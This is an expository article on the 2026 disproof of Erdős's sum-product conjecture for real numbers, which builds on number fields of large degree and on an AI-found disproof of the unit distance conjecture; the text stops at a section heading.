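# The 2026 disproof of Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers, and the AI proof that inspired it

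## The sum-product conjecture and the number theory needed to follow its disproof

In the 1970s the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős proposed the sum-product conjecture, which says that a large finite set of numbers cannot have both few sums and few products. At the end of May 2026, Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov disproved it for the real numbers in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). They had returned to the problem because of a proof that OpenAI announced on 20 May, in which an unreleased AI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about points in the plane one unit apart. Both disproofs take their examples from number fields of very large degree. A number field is a system of numbers made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions.

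### Few sums or few products

Let A be a finite set of numbers. Its sum set A+A consists of all sums a+b with a and b in A, where a and b may be the same element, and its product set AA consists of all products ab. Each value counts once, however many pairs produce it. Two sets of five numbers show the range of what can happen:

| A | A+A | AA |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 (9 values) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 16, 20, 25 (14 values) |
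| {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 18, 20, 24, 32 (15 values) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 (9 values) |

Five numbers form 15 pairs, including each number paired with itself, so they have at most 15 different sums and 15 different products. If the numbers are positive, they have at least 9 of each. The first set is an arithmetic progression (equal steps). Its sums collide as often as possible, but only one pair of its products does (1×4 and 2×2). The second set is a geometric progression (equal ratios), so its products collide as often as possible and few, if any, of its sums do. For a set of |A| positive numbers, the minimum is 2|A|−1 and the maximum is about half of |A|².

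Erdős conjectured that at least one of the two sets always comes close to the maximum:

max(|A+A|, |AA|) ≥ |A|^(2−o(1)).

The symbol o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to 0 as A grows. If the conjecture holds, every large enough set A has at least |A|^1.99 sums or at least |A|^1.99 products. The same is true for any other exponent below 2, though for one closer to 2, such as 1.999, the sets may have to be larger.

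The conjecture cannot be strengthened to require a fixed fraction of |A|², because the multiplication table is a counterexample, as the textbook chapter *Sum-Product Problem* explains. Take A to be the whole numbers from 1 to N. There are only 2N−1 sums, so there would have to be enough distinct products to reach that fraction. A typical whole number up to N has about log log N prime factors, so a typical entry in the table has about twice that many. But a typical whole number up to N² still has only about log log N, because squaring N barely changes log log N. Most entries therefore have unusually many prime factors for their size. Such numbers are scarce enough that the count of distinct products falls below any fixed fraction of N² as N grows. Kevin Ford showed in 2008 that, up to a constant factor, this count is N² divided by (log N)^0.086 and by (log log N)^1.5.

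A loss of this kind is consistent with the conjecture. Dividing N² by log N, a larger loss than Ford's, leaves N^1.81 when N is a million and N^1.976 when N is 10^100, and the exponent keeps rising towards 2. A power saving, meaning a bound |A|^(2−c) with a fixed c > 0, would contradict the conjecture. The same c must work for arbitrarily large sets, so no single finite set can be a counterexample.

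### Where the conjecture came from

The conjecture first appeared in print in Erdős's *Some recent problems and results in graph theory, combinatorics and number theory*, in the proceedings of a 1976 conference in Baton Rouge. Erdős wrote that it "presumably holds" for integers, real numbers and complex numbers, but that he could not prove even the much weaker bound |A|^(1+ε) for integers. He dated the idea to 18 months earlier, which is why press accounts give both 1974 and 1976. A 2019 Quanta Magazine article instead dated the problem to 1983, the year the first theorem about it was published. That theorem is also why many people call it the Erdős–Szemerédi conjecture.

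Erdős was always mainly interested in the integers. A year later, in *Problems and results on combinatorial number theory III* (1977), he restated the conjecture for integers and called it extremely difficult, "unless of course an obvious point is being overlooked". He extended it to real and complex numbers at the end of the passage, in a single sentence that covers several related conjectures.

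In 1983, Erdős and Endre Szemerédi proved in *On sums and products of integers* that any set of n integers has at least n^(1+c) distinct sums and products taken together, for some small fixed c. They also gave a construction that keeps both counts low, which matters for what came later because it relies entirely on prime factors. For a large number x, the set consists of all products of exactly 2j different primes below (log x)³, with j chosen so that every product stays below x. The size of this set, n, is about x^(2/3). Its sums are all less than 2x, so there are at most about n^(3/2) of them, far below n².

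There are also fewer distinct products than one would expect, because the product of two such numbers has many prime factors, which can be split between the two numbers in many ways. For example, 210 = 2·3·5·7 can be written as 6×35, 10×21 or 14×15. A product of 2j primes can be split in roughly 2^(2j) ways, so the number of distinct products is smaller than n² by about that factor. Erdős and Szemerédi obtained sets with at most n^(2−c/log log n) sums and at most that many products.

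They expected this to be close to the truth. The saving in the exponent, c/log log n, tends to 0, so their sets are consistent with the conjecture. But it shrinks very slowly, since log log n is about 5.4 for n = 10^100 and still below 15 for a number with a million digits. Computing examples was therefore unlikely to show whether the exponent tends to 2 or to a slightly smaller number.

### What mathematicians could prove for real sets

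Erdős and Szemerédi did not try to find a good value of c. Melvyn Nathanson later showed that their approach gives the exponent 1+1/31, and Ford raised this to 1+1/15 (Rudnev and Stevens, 2020, *An update on the sum-product problem*). György Elekes made the first large improvement in 1997, using geometry.

Elekes looked at the points in the plane whose first coordinate is a sum from A+A and whose second is a product from AA. For every two elements a and a′ of A, he drew the line y = a(x−a′). This line contains the point (a′+b, ab) for every b in A, so each of the |A|² lines passes through at least |A| of the points. A theorem of Szemerédi and William Trotter limits how often a given number of lines can meet a given number of points. It implies that there must be at least a constant times |A|^(5/2) points here. The number of points is |A+A| times |AA|, so one of these two factors must be at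 least about |A|^(5/4).

József Solymosi improved 5/4 to 4/3 with another picture, in *Bounding multiplicative energy by the sumset* (2008). Suppose that all elements of A are positive, and plot the grid of points (a, b) with both coordinates in A. Draw lines from the origin through the grid. If A has few products, then many coincidences ab = cd occur, and each coincidence puts two grid points on the same line, so some lines carry many points. Now add a point on one of these rich lines to a point on the next steeper one, coordinate by coordinate. The result lies strictly between the two lines. Different pairs give different results, and different neighbouring lines give results in different wedges, so nothing coincides. Every result has both its coordinates in A+A. Counting them yields

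|A+A|² · |AA| ≥ |A|^(4−o(1)),

and if neither set is larger than M, then M³ is at least |A|^(4−o(1)), which gives 4/3.

Progress past 4/3 has been steady but tiny. Sergei Konyagin and Ilya Shkredov first got beyond it in 2015, and their *New results on sum-products in R* (2016) reached 4/3+c for every c below 5/9813. George Shakan improved on that, followed by Rudnev and Stevens. Bloom then raised the exponent to 4/3+2/951 in 2025, the year before he helped to disprove the conjecture. Cushman's *A Note on the Sum-Product Problem and the Convex Sumset Problem* (2025) raised it to 4/3+10/4407 that December, in work he had begun on a summer research programme at Indiana University. This was the record when the disproof appeared. Zhang, Wang and Zeng's *A Refined Sum-Product Estimate via Higher Energies* (2026) has since proved 135/101, which is 4/3+1/303.

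Take a set of a million real numbers, and ignore constants and o(1) terms. Under the conjecture, it would have had 10^12 sums or products. Solymosi's theorem guarantees 10^8, and improvements over the next eighteen years raise that by about 5 per cent. The disproof lowered the upper bound on the exponent and left these lower bounds unchanged. The best published upper bound is 1.95835, from sets that the same three mathematicians, Zhang, Zeng and Wang, built in October 2026 (*Ideal-Smooth Sets and an Explicit Upper Bound for the Real Sum-Product Exponent*). The true exponent for real sets lies between 1.3366 and 1.95835.

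### Why people believed it

The two sets of five numbers illustrate the usual motivation for the conjecture. A set with few sums resembles an arithmetic progression, a set with few products resembles a geometric one, and it is hard to picture a set that resembles both.

Solymosi's inequality makes part of this intuition rigorous. If |A+A| is at most 100·|A|, then |AA| must be almost |A|². More generally, a set with only |A|^(2−c) products must have at least about |A|^(1+c/2) sums. In a counterexample, therefore, both the sum set and the product set had to exceed |A| by a factor of some fixed power of |A|, which ruled out near-copies of an arithmetic progression. Every known attempt to keep both sets small, from the multiplication table to the 1983 construction, had brought the larger set below |A|² only by a factor smaller than any fixed power of |A|.

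For real numbers, however, this evidence was weaker than it seemed. The 1983 paper repeated the extension to real and complex numbers, but qualified it with "perhaps". Later authors nevertheless came to state the conjecture routinely for real numbers, as Cushman and the textbook chapter do. One likely reason is that most proofs in the field, as Bloom and colleagues observe, contain no number theory and so apply to any set of real numbers. Elekes and Solymosi, for example, used points, lines and slopes. Because such proofs treat integers and other real numbers alike, they gave people little reason to ask whether the conjecture might hold for integers but not for real numbers in general.

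An earlier problem had hinted that real numbers behave differently from integers. Erdős once thought that for any n pairs of integers (a₁, b₁), …, (aₙ, bₙ), the n sums aᵢ+bᵢ and the n products aᵢbᵢ must include more than n different values. In the 1977 paper he reported that A. Rubin had shown this to be much too optimistic, and that for real numbers some constant times √n values can be enough. Suppose we choose √n numbers as sums and √n numbers as products. For each sum s and product p, the equation x²−sx+p = 0 has two roots that add up to s and multiply to p, and these roots are real if s is large enough. This gives n pairs whose sums and products take at most 2√n values. Erdős thought it almost certain that integers behave the same way, so he did not take the example as a warning about real numbers. But the construction depends on being free to take roots of polynomials.

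The integers do not offer that freedom, and Bloom and colleagues point out that their disproof does not rule out the original conjecture for integers. *Products of translates* (2026), a paper from November, still poses it as a question.

### Number fields and their embeddings

A number field consists of the rational numbers (the fractions), a root of a polynomial, and all the numbers you can then make by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For example, the number field Q(√3) consists of all numbers a+b√3 with a and b rational. Dividing one of these numbers by another that isn't zero gives a number of the same form. For instance, 1/(2+√3) = 2−√3, because (2+√3)(2−√3) = 4−3 = 1.

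The degree of a field, usually written d, is its dimension over the rational numbers, or the number of rational coefficients needed to describe one element. The field Q(√3) has degree 2. Adding √2 raises the degree to 4, because every element then has the form p+q√2+r√3+s√6.

Inside Q(√3), all that algebra knows of √3 is that its square is 3. The number −√3 has the same property. Hence there are two ways to read an element as an actual number, and mathematicians call them embeddings:

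- σ₁ sends a+b√3 to a+b·1.732…
- σ₂ sends a+b√3 to a−b·1.732…

σ₁ sends 2+√3 to about 3.73, and σ₂ sends it to about 0.27. Both embeddings preserve sums and products. For example, (2+√3)(1+√3) = 5+3√3, and switching the sign of √3 throughout gives another true equation, (2−√3)(1−√3) = 5−3√3.

A number field of degree d has exactly d embeddings into the complex numbers. The field is totally real if every embedding has its image in the real numbers. For example, Q(√3) is totally real, but Q(∛2) is not, because the equation x³ = 2 has one real solution and two non-real ones.

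Embeddings never send two different elements to the same number. So if A is a finite set in a totally real field, applying any one embedding to it gives a set of real numbers with the same number of sums and the same number of products as A. One can therefore control all d values of each element while building the set, then keep only the values from one embedding at the end.

### Algebraic integers and the norm

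Counting inside a number field requires a counterpart of the whole numbers. An algebraic integer is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. For example, 2+√3 is an algebraic integer because it solves x²−4x+1 = 0, but √3/2 is not. In Q(√3), the algebraic integers are the numbers a+b√3 with a and b whole. The rule is not always that simple. In Q(√5), the golden ratio (1+√5)/2 is also an algebraic integer, because it is a root of x²−x−1. Sums, differences and products of algebraic integers are algebraic integers, but quotients usually are not.

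The norm of an element is the product of its values under all d embeddings. In Q(√3) the norm of a+b√3 is (a+b√3)(a−b√3) = a²−3b². The norm of 1+√3 is therefore 1−3 = −2. The norm of 2+√3 is 4−3 = 1, which matches the product of its two values, approximately 3.73 and 0.27, up to rounding. The norm of a product is the product of the norms.

Much of this subject relies on the fact that the norm of an algebraic integer is a whole number, and is 0 only for the element 0. A nonzero algebraic integer therefore has a norm of at least 1 in size. Since the norm is the product of the element's values, those values cannot all be less than 1 in size. For example, 7−4√3 is about 0.07 under σ₁ and about 13.93 under σ₂, and its norm is 1.

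Norms also show how ordinary primes factor in a larger field. The prime 13 equals (4+√3)(4−√3), so it is no longer prime in Q(√3). The prime 5 does not factor in this way. A prime that factors into d different primes in a field of degree d is called a split prime. In many fields the definition must use prime ideals, which take the place of factors that do not exist as individual numbers, but the idea is the same as for 13.

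### The lattice of algebraic integers

On the real line, any interval, however short, contains infinitely many algebraic integers a+b√3 with a and b whole numbers. This is because they can be arbitrarily close to 0: the elements 2−√3, 7−4√3 and 26−15√3 are about 0.27, 0.07 and 0.02, and the sequence continues. The two embeddings together give each element x a point (σ₁(x), σ₂(x)) in the plane, where the algebraic integers are spaced regularly. The number 1 becomes (1, 1), √3 becomes about (1.73, −1.73), and the algebraic integers are all the whole-number combinations of these two vectors. They form a lattice, a regular grid of points that repeats in every direction.

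In a totally real field of degree d, the same construction gives a lattice in d-dimensional space. Its points cannot be arbitrarily close together, because the difference of two distinct algebraic integers has a norm of absolute value at least 1, so the two differ by at least 1 in at least one of the d coordinates.

The discriminant measures how thinly the lattice is spread. It is the square of the volume of one lattice cell. For Q(√3), the cell is the parallelogram spanned by (1, 1) and (1.73, −1.73), with area 2√3 ≈ 3.46, so the discriminant is 12. A larger discriminant means fewer algebraic integers in the same amount of space. For example, the square in which both values lie between −10 and 10 has area 400, so it should contain about 400/3.46 ≈ 115 algebraic integers of Q(√3). The actual count is 119.

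For a general totally real field with discriminant Δ, Bloom and colleagues use a cruder estimate that holds in every degree. The number of algebraic integers with all d values between −X and X is at least X^d/√Δ and at most (2X+1)^d. The upper bound holds because cubes of side 1 centred on the corresponding lattice points do not overlap and all fit into a cube of side 2X+1. For the lower bound, a box of side X contains X^d/√Δ lattice points on average as its position varies, so in some position it contains at least that many. Subtracting one of those points from all of them gives algebraic integers whose values lie between −X and X.

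As the degree d grows, the number of algebraic integers in a box depends on how fast Δ grows with it. Mathematicians therefore compare fields by the root discriminant, which is the d-th root of Δ. If it stays below a constant C, the number of algebraic integers in a box with sides of a large fixed length grows exponentially with d. Otherwise, the sides have to keep getting longer to contain that many. Obvious ways of building large fields do not keep the root discriminant bounded. For example, adding √2, √5 and √7 in turn to Q(√3) raises it from 3.46 to 6.93, then 15.5, then 41. Keeping it bounded as the degree goes to infinity requires a cleverer sequence of fields, known as a tower. Jacques Martinet was the first to construct such towers of totally real fields.

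### The lattice of units

A unit is an algebraic integer whose inverse is also an algebraic integer, or equivalently, an algebraic integer of norm 1 or −1. The only units among the whole numbers are 1 and −1, but number fields can have many more. For example, 2+√3 is a unit in Q(√3), with inverse 2−√3. Its integer powers are also units, and every unit in Q(√3) is one of these powers or the negative of one.

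| Unit | Value under σ₁ | Value under σ₂ | Logarithms of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2+√3 | 3.73 | 0.268 | 1.317, −1.317 |
| 7+4√3 | 13.93 | 0.0718 | 2.634, −2.634 |
| 26+15√3 | 51.98 | 0.0192 | 3.951, −3.951 |

The last column shows why logarithms suit units. Multiplying two units adds their logarithms, so a geometric progression becomes evenly spaced points. Because a unit's values multiply to 1 or −1, the logarithms of their sizes add to 0, so the points for Q(√3) all lie on one line through the origin.

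In a totally real field of degree d, each unit has d logarithms that add up to 0, so the units correspond to points in a flat space of dimension d−1. These points form a full lattice there, by Dirichlet's unit theorem (u and −u share a point). The regulator measures the spacing of this lattice, as the discriminant does for the first one. The volume of a cell is √d times the regulator, so units are plentiful when the regulator is small. For Q(√3) the regulator is log(2+√3) = 1.317, and neighbouring points on the line are √2×1.317 apart. Bloom and colleagues note that in a totally real field of degree 2 or more the regulator is never larger than the discriminant, so a tower with a bounded root discriminant keeps both lattices dense.

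Units are very rare in any one field. In Q(√3), for example, only 30 units have both logarithms between −10 and 10. Both values of such a unit are at most e^10, or about 22,000, in size, and about 560 million algebraic integers meet that bound. Units become even rarer as the bound Y on the logarithms increases, because the number of units grows like Y^(d−1) while the number of algebraic integers grows like e^(dY).

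The comparison changes if Y stays fixed while the degree d increases along one of Martinet's towers. For large enough Y, the number of units and the number N of algebraic integers whose values are at most e^Y both grow exponentially in d. The number of units is therefore N^c, where c may vary with d but stays above a fixed positive constant. By contrast, only about log N of the first N whole numbers are powers of 2.

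## What the mathematicians took from OpenAI's unit distance proof

Two of the four mathematicians who disproved the sum-product conjecture, Bloom and Sawin, had studied OpenAI's proof before it became public. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture came from a general-purpose reasoning model, which the company had been testing on a collection of Erdős problems. It published the proof as *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, together with a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom and Sawin. The companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), gave a shorter version of the proof and included the mathematicians' comments. OpenAI's proof did not specify the size of the effect. *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* (Sawin, 2026), a paper of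 the same date, showed that for arbitrarily large n, some sets of n points have more than n^1.014 pairs at distance 1.

The sum-product preprint followed about a week later, around 27 May. On 31 May Bloom published a blog post explaining the idea behind both disproofs.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom's post counts ordered pairs, so two points p and q that are one unit apart give two pairs, (p, q) and (q, p). OpenAI's paper counts them as one. The factor of 2 does not change the exponent, and the counts below follow Bloom.

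A row of n points with unit spacing has 2n−2 ordered pairs at distance 1, so about 2n pairs are easy to get. An X by X grid with the same spacing has n = X² points and 4X(X−1) such pairs, or about 4n, because every point inside the grid has four neighbours.

Erdős found more equal distances in the same grid by choosing a length other than 1. Only four grid vectors have length 1, but sixteen have length √65, because 65 = 1²+8² = 4²+7². If we shrink a large grid by a factor of √65, nearly every point has sixteen others at distance 1.

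The number 65 works well because its prime factors, 5 and 13, factor further in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a+bi with a and b integers. We have 5 = (2+i)(2−i) and 13 = (3+2i)(3−2i). Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying gives, for example, (2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i or (2+i)(3−2i) = 8−i, both of length √65. With t different primes that factor this way, there are 2^t choices, and multiplying each result by 1, i, −1 or −i gives 4·2^t vectors of the same length. The odd primes that factor this way are those that leave remainder 1 on division by 4.

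The grid has to be wide enough to contain these vectors, so the product of the primes cannot be much larger than n. This limits the construction to about log n/log log n primes, and with them Erdős obtained n^(1+c/log log n) pairs for some constant c > 0. He conjectured that this was essentially the best possible. Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved the best known upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), in 1984.

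### Turning a constant factor into a power

Bloom's post introduces the shared idea with a set that involves neither distances nor products:

A = {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}.

The set A has 26 distinct sums a+b and 25 distinct differences a−b. Most sets have more differences than sums, because a+b and b+a are equal while a−b and b−a usually are not. The gap grows if we take all lists of d numbers from A and add or subtract them entry by entry. These 8^d lists have 26^d sums and 25^d differences. Since 26 is about 25^1.012, the number of sums is the number of differences raised to a power of about 1.012, for every d.

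Reading each list as the digits of a number in base 100 turns it back into a whole number. No two entries add up to more than 28, so adding two of these numbers never requires carrying, and distinct sums of lists remain distinct. The same is true of differences.

Suppose that a construction in d dimensions has B^d elements and beats the obvious bound by a factor of C^d, where B and C do not change as d grows. The gain is then the number of elements raised to the fixed power log C/log B. A constant factor on its own would not matter for a conjecture about exponents, but it is enough to refute one if each added dimension multiplies the gain by that factor.

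The trick almost works immediately for sums and products. The set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} has 9 sums and 14 products, so lists of d numbers from it, added and multiplied entry by entry, have 9^d sums and 14^d products. There are 5^d lists, and 14 is about 5^1.64, so neither count exceeds the 1.64th power of the number of lists. The sum-product conjecture is therefore false for lists of unlimited length.

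A counterexample made of lists of numbers does not by itself disprove the conjecture for real numbers, because turning each list into a single number in base 100 preserves sums but not products. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 4) become 102 and 304. Multiplying the lists entry by entry gives (3, 8), which becomes 308, but 102 × 304 is 31,008.

Number fields avoid this problem. The d values of an element of a totally real field form a list, and keeping only the first entry of every list leaves the numbers of sums and products unchanged. However, one can no longer choose the entries independently, and B and C can stay constant only if the root discriminant stays bounded.

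The same reasoning applies to distances, with complex numbers as entries. A 10 by 10 grid has 100 points and 360 ordered pairs at distance 1. There are 100^f lists of f grid points, and 360^f ordered pairs of lists differ by a step of length 1 in every entry. Since 360 is about 100^1.28, a planar set of n points with the same counts would have about n^1.28 unit distances. Keeping only the first entry of each list gives points in the plane, but only 100 different ones. In a number field, no two elements share a first entry, so no points would be lost. The question is then whether there are number fields of growing degree in which exponentially many elements have size 1 under every embedding.

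Erdős kept the Gaussian integers and used more and more primes, whereas the OpenAI model fixed the primes and varied the field, as Arul Shankar notes in the companion paper. In a later paper, Pohoata calls the two methods horizontal and vertical amplification. Terence Tao compares them with a rough calculation in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. For t primes of similar size and a field of degree D, one can hope for about n^(1+log 2/log t) pairs at unit distance among n points, where log n is roughly D·t·log t. If D is fixed, t has to grow almost as fast as log n, and the result is Erdős's bound. If t is fixed and D grows, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

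Sawin calculates in the companion paper that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other single field of the right kind only gives Erdős's bound again.

### How OpenAI's model built its point sets

The elements of size 1 cannot be algebraic integers. By a theorem of Leopold Kronecker, an algebraic integer that has size 1 under every embedding is a root of unity, meaning that some power of it equals 1. A field of degree d contains at most 2d² of these, far fewer than the C^d that the argument needs.

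The model used fractions instead. For example, (3+4i)/5 has size 1, since 3²+4² = 5², and it equals (2+i)/(2−i). Any nonzero Gaussian integer divided by its complex conjugate (the same number with the sign of i reversed) has size 1. When the two numbers are the factors of a prime such as 5 = (2+i)(2−i), the quotient is not a root of unity.

To do this in high degree, take a totally real field L of degree f and add i to get a field K. Then take t ordinary primes that split completely in L and leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Each prime factors into f prime ideals in L, and each of those factors into two conjugate prime ideals in K, as 5 does in the Gaussian integers. This gives tf conjugate pairs, so there are 2^(tf) ways to choose one ideal from each pair.

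An ideal in K need not come from a single number, so a choice does not always give an element of size 1 directly. The class number h(K) is the number of classes into which the ideals of K fall, where two ideals are in the same class if their quotient comes from a number. At least 2^(tf)/h(K) of the chosen products must therefore lie in one class. Dividing them all by one fixed member of that class gives numbers α, and dividing each α by its conjugate gives an element that has size 1 under every embedding, because L is totally real and so conjugation in K always corresponds to ordinary complex conjugation.

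A bounded root discriminant keeps the class number below H^f for some constant H. The construction therefore gives at least (2^t/H)^f elements, which grows exponentially in f if 2^t > H.

This condition is the hard part, because forcing primes to split restricts the choice of fields. The model began with a cubic field whose discriminant comes from ℓ chosen primes. A criterion of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich shows that the tower above such a field can be infinite even when one forces a limited number of further primes to split. The permitted number grows like ℓ², while log H grows only like ℓ·log ℓ. The model could therefore choose ℓ large enough to make 2^t exceed H, then hold both fixed while the degree went to infinity.

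It remains to turn these elements into points in the plane:

1. Let Q be the product of the t primes. All the elements have denominators dividing Q², whatever the degree, so they belong to one lattice in a space with f complex coordinates. Two points of this lattice always differ by at least 1/Q² in some coordinate.
2. Shift the lattice suitably and keep the points whose coordinates all have size at most R. There are at most (4RQ²)^(2f) of these.
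3. Adding one of the elements to a point moves every coordinate by exactly 1. Some of the moved points fall outside the region. The loss is exponential in f, but a large R makes it smaller than the gain.
4. Keep only the first coordinate. Different lattice points give different points in the plane, and each move becomes a step of length 1.

The number of points is at most exponential in f, and the average number of neighbours is at least exponential in f. That gives n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ > 0.

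After reading the proof, Sawin found that a single split prime is enough. If P and P′ are conjugate prime ideals, there are k+1 products of k factors, each P or P′, so a large k can replace a large t. The companion paper does this with the prime 101 and obtains the exponent 1+6.24·10^−38. The exponent barely exceeds 1 because k is about 7.6·10^17 and the denominators contain 101^(2k).

Sawin's separate paper raises the exponent to 1.014114 by tightening every step. For example, it lets some primes split only partially, which makes a suitable tower much easier to find. According to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a page that tracks the bounds, the paper also shows that this method cannot take the exponent beyond about 1.243. By about 25 May, a MathOverflow answer by Naslund, written with help from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had raised the exponent to 1.03583, which Tao's July post gives as the record.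 *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) later reproduced Sawin's parameters with open-source software and improved on them.

### Unit distances from units

*Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* gives a construction, found by Anthropic's model Mythos, that needs no split primes. Kronecker's theorem only concerns numbers that have absolute value 1 under every embedding. A point set in the plane uses one embedding, so the numbers can have larger absolute values under the others.

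The construction uses a field K of degree d with both real and complex embeddings, and algebraic integers a and b in K with a²+b² = 4. A real embedding sends (a/2, b/2) to a point on the unit circle, while under a complex embedding a² and b² can both be huge and nearly cancel. Each solution corresponds to a unit (a+bi)/2 in the field K(i). The logarithms of these units form a lattice with one dimension for each pair of complex embeddings, which gives d/4 dimensions in the fields the paper uses. There are therefore about T^(d/4) solutions whose logarithms have size at most T, up to a factor exponential in d.

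The point set consists of all pairs (x/2, y/2), where x and y are algebraic integers of K whose values under every embedding are at most M in size. One real embedding maps these pairs into the plane. Adding a solution (a/2, b/2) moves a point by exactly 1. T can be as large as log(M/4), so a larger M allows more solutions but also adds more points.

The paper sets M = d² and obtains n^(1+c·log log log n/log log n) pairs. This refutes the conjecture that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C, which is the version OpenAI gave its model. It does not refute the weaker conjecture of an n^(1+o(1)) upper bound, because the extra exponent still tends to 0. The exponent tends to 0 because setting M = d² makes the number of points about d^(4d), which grows faster than any exponential in d. With a sufficiently large constant M, the same inequalities give n^(1+c) for a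 fixed c > 0.

Tao also credits Mythos with observing that much simpler fields give a result between those of Erdős and OpenAI. These fields come from adding i and many square roots to the rational numbers. Their root discriminant is unbounded but grows slowly enough to give n^(1+c/log log log n) pairs. Levent Alpöge's one-page disproof of the n^(1+C/log log n) conjecture uses fields of this kind. On 11 June, AI systems from Anthropic, Harmonic and OpenAI translated the disproof into the proof-checking language Lean in one working day, according to the project page *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*.

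### What carried over to sums and products

For the sum-product problem, Bloom and colleagues kept the framework of OpenAI's proof. They used number fields of growing degree with bounded root discriminant, chose elements by bounding their values under every embedding at once, and kept a single embedding at the end. They wanted real numbers, so they used totally real fields and did not add i. Their constant-factor saving, a factor of 2 in the number of products, becomes 2^d in degree d. The set has at most B^d elements for a constant B, so the saving is at least a fixed power of the set's size.

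An earlier version of their argument also kept the small split primes. To keep the number of distinct products small, they needed a large set of numbers whose products with one another coincide very often. One way to get such a set is to build the numbers from a few primes, as Erdős and Szemerédi did in 1983. In a field of degree d, each split prime supplies d prime ideals, so a few split primes supply many. The earlier version used elements divisible by no other prime ideals.

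The mathematicians were then surprised to find that they could use units instead, which made the split primes "completely unnecessary". For unit distances, the elements of K had to have size exactly 1 under every embedding, and the only algebraic integers that do are roots of unity. The sum-product problem only requires the numbers to stay within fixed bounds, and a tower with bounded root discriminant has exponentially many units that do.

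Dropping the split primes removed most of the difficult number theory. The mathematicians no longer had to build a tower in which chosen primes split, so they could use the totally real towers that Martinet published in 1978. They also no longer had to sort ideals into classes, because units are already numbers. But they still expect split primes to be useful for finding the best possible exponent.

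## The counterexample, step by step

Theorem 1.1 of Bloom and colleagues is the disproof itself. For some constant c > 0 there are arbitrarily large finite sets A of real numbers with

max(|A+A|, |AA|) ≤ |A|^(2−c).

They deduce it from Theorem 1.2, which concerns number fields. It provides a constant D and, for infinitely many d, a totally real field of degree d. For every X ≥ 1, this field contains a finite set A of algebraic integers with

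- X^d ≤ |A| ≤ (DX)^d,
- |A+A| ≤ D^d · |A|,
- |AA| ≤ |A|²/2^d.

The first theorem follows from the second by taking X = D². Then A has at least D^(2d) elements, so D^d is at most √|A|, and there are at most |A|^(3/2) sums. A also has at most D^(3d) elements, so 2^d is at least |A|^c with c = log 2/(3 log D), and there are at most |A|^(2−c) products. Since D does not depend on d, the same c works for all of these sets, however large they are.

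A larger X gives fewer sums and a smaller saving on products. With X = D^(1/ε), the set has at most |A|^(1+ε) sums and at most |A|^(2−cε) products, for another constant c. Solymosi's inequality implies that a set with so few sums has at least |A|^(2−2ε−o(1)) products, so a better construction could improve the saving only by increasing c.

### A model in the whole numbers

The construction behind Theorem 1.2 is a high-dimensional version of a simple set of whole numbers. Take a short geometric progression G = {1, 2, 4, 8} and an interval P = {16, 17, …, 31}, and let A = GP be the set of all products of an element of G and an element of P. The largest element of P is less than twice the smallest, so the blocks P, 2P, 4P and 8P do not overlap, and A has 4×16 = 64 elements. (If P started at 1 instead, there would be repeats, such as 2×8 = 1×16.)

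A product of two elements of A is an element of GG times an element of PP. GG consists of the 7 powers of 2 from 1 to 64, and PP has at most 136 elements, because P has 136 pairs of elements, counting each element paired with itself. So A has at most 7×136 = 952 products. The sums of two elements of A are whole numbers between 32 and 496, so there are at most 465 of them. A set of 64 numbers could have up to 2,080 sums and 2,080 products, and A has fewer than half that many of each.

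Products of powers of 2 coincide so often that GG is hardly larger than G, which keeps AA small. Because P is an interval, the elements of A lie within a fairly short stretch of whole numbers, which keeps A+A small. But multiplying by G lengthens that stretch, raising the largest element from 31 in P to 248 in A.

This lengthening limits the model. With k powers of 2 and an interval from N to 2N−1, the set has kN elements. It has at most about kN² products, which is |A|² divided by k. The sums go up to almost 2^(k+1)·N, so the bound on them is useless if 2^k is much larger than N. If N = 2^k, the set has k·2^k elements and k is roughly log₂|A|. The bound on products is then smaller than |A|² by a factor of about log|A|, while a fixed k gives only a constant factor. With k = 1,000, the set has about 10^304 elements and at most |A|^1.990 products. With k = 1,000,000, the bound is |A|^1.99998.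 The exponent tends to 2 as k grows, as the conjecture requires.

In *A low-energy decomposition theorem* (2015), Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley had used a set of this kind to refute a stronger statement. They worked with the additive and multiplicative energies of a set A. The additive energy is the number of ways to choose a, b, a′ and b′ from A with a+b = a′+b′, and the multiplicative energy is the number of ways with ab = a′b′. Both lie between |A|² and |A|³. A set with few sums must have high additive energy, because many of its |A|² pairs must have the same sum.

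They proved that every finite set A of real numbers splits into two parts, one with additive energy and the other with multiplicative energy at most about |A|^(3−2/33). Lowering the exponent to 2+ε for every ε > 0 would prove the sum-product conjecture, but their example shows that this is impossible. The example multiplies each of the first N^(2/3) odd numbers by each of the first N^(1/3) powers of 2, which gives a set of about N numbers. Any half of this set has both additive and multiplicative energy at least a constant times N^(7/3).

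The same set also has a power saving in its products, with at most 4N^(5/3) of them. But it is not a counterexample to the sum-product conjecture, because it has close to the maximum number of sums. In most pairs, the two powers of 2 are so far apart that the binary digits of the two numbers do not overlap, so their sum determines both numbers. The high additive energy comes from the small minority of pairs that share a power of 2.

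### The same set in a number field

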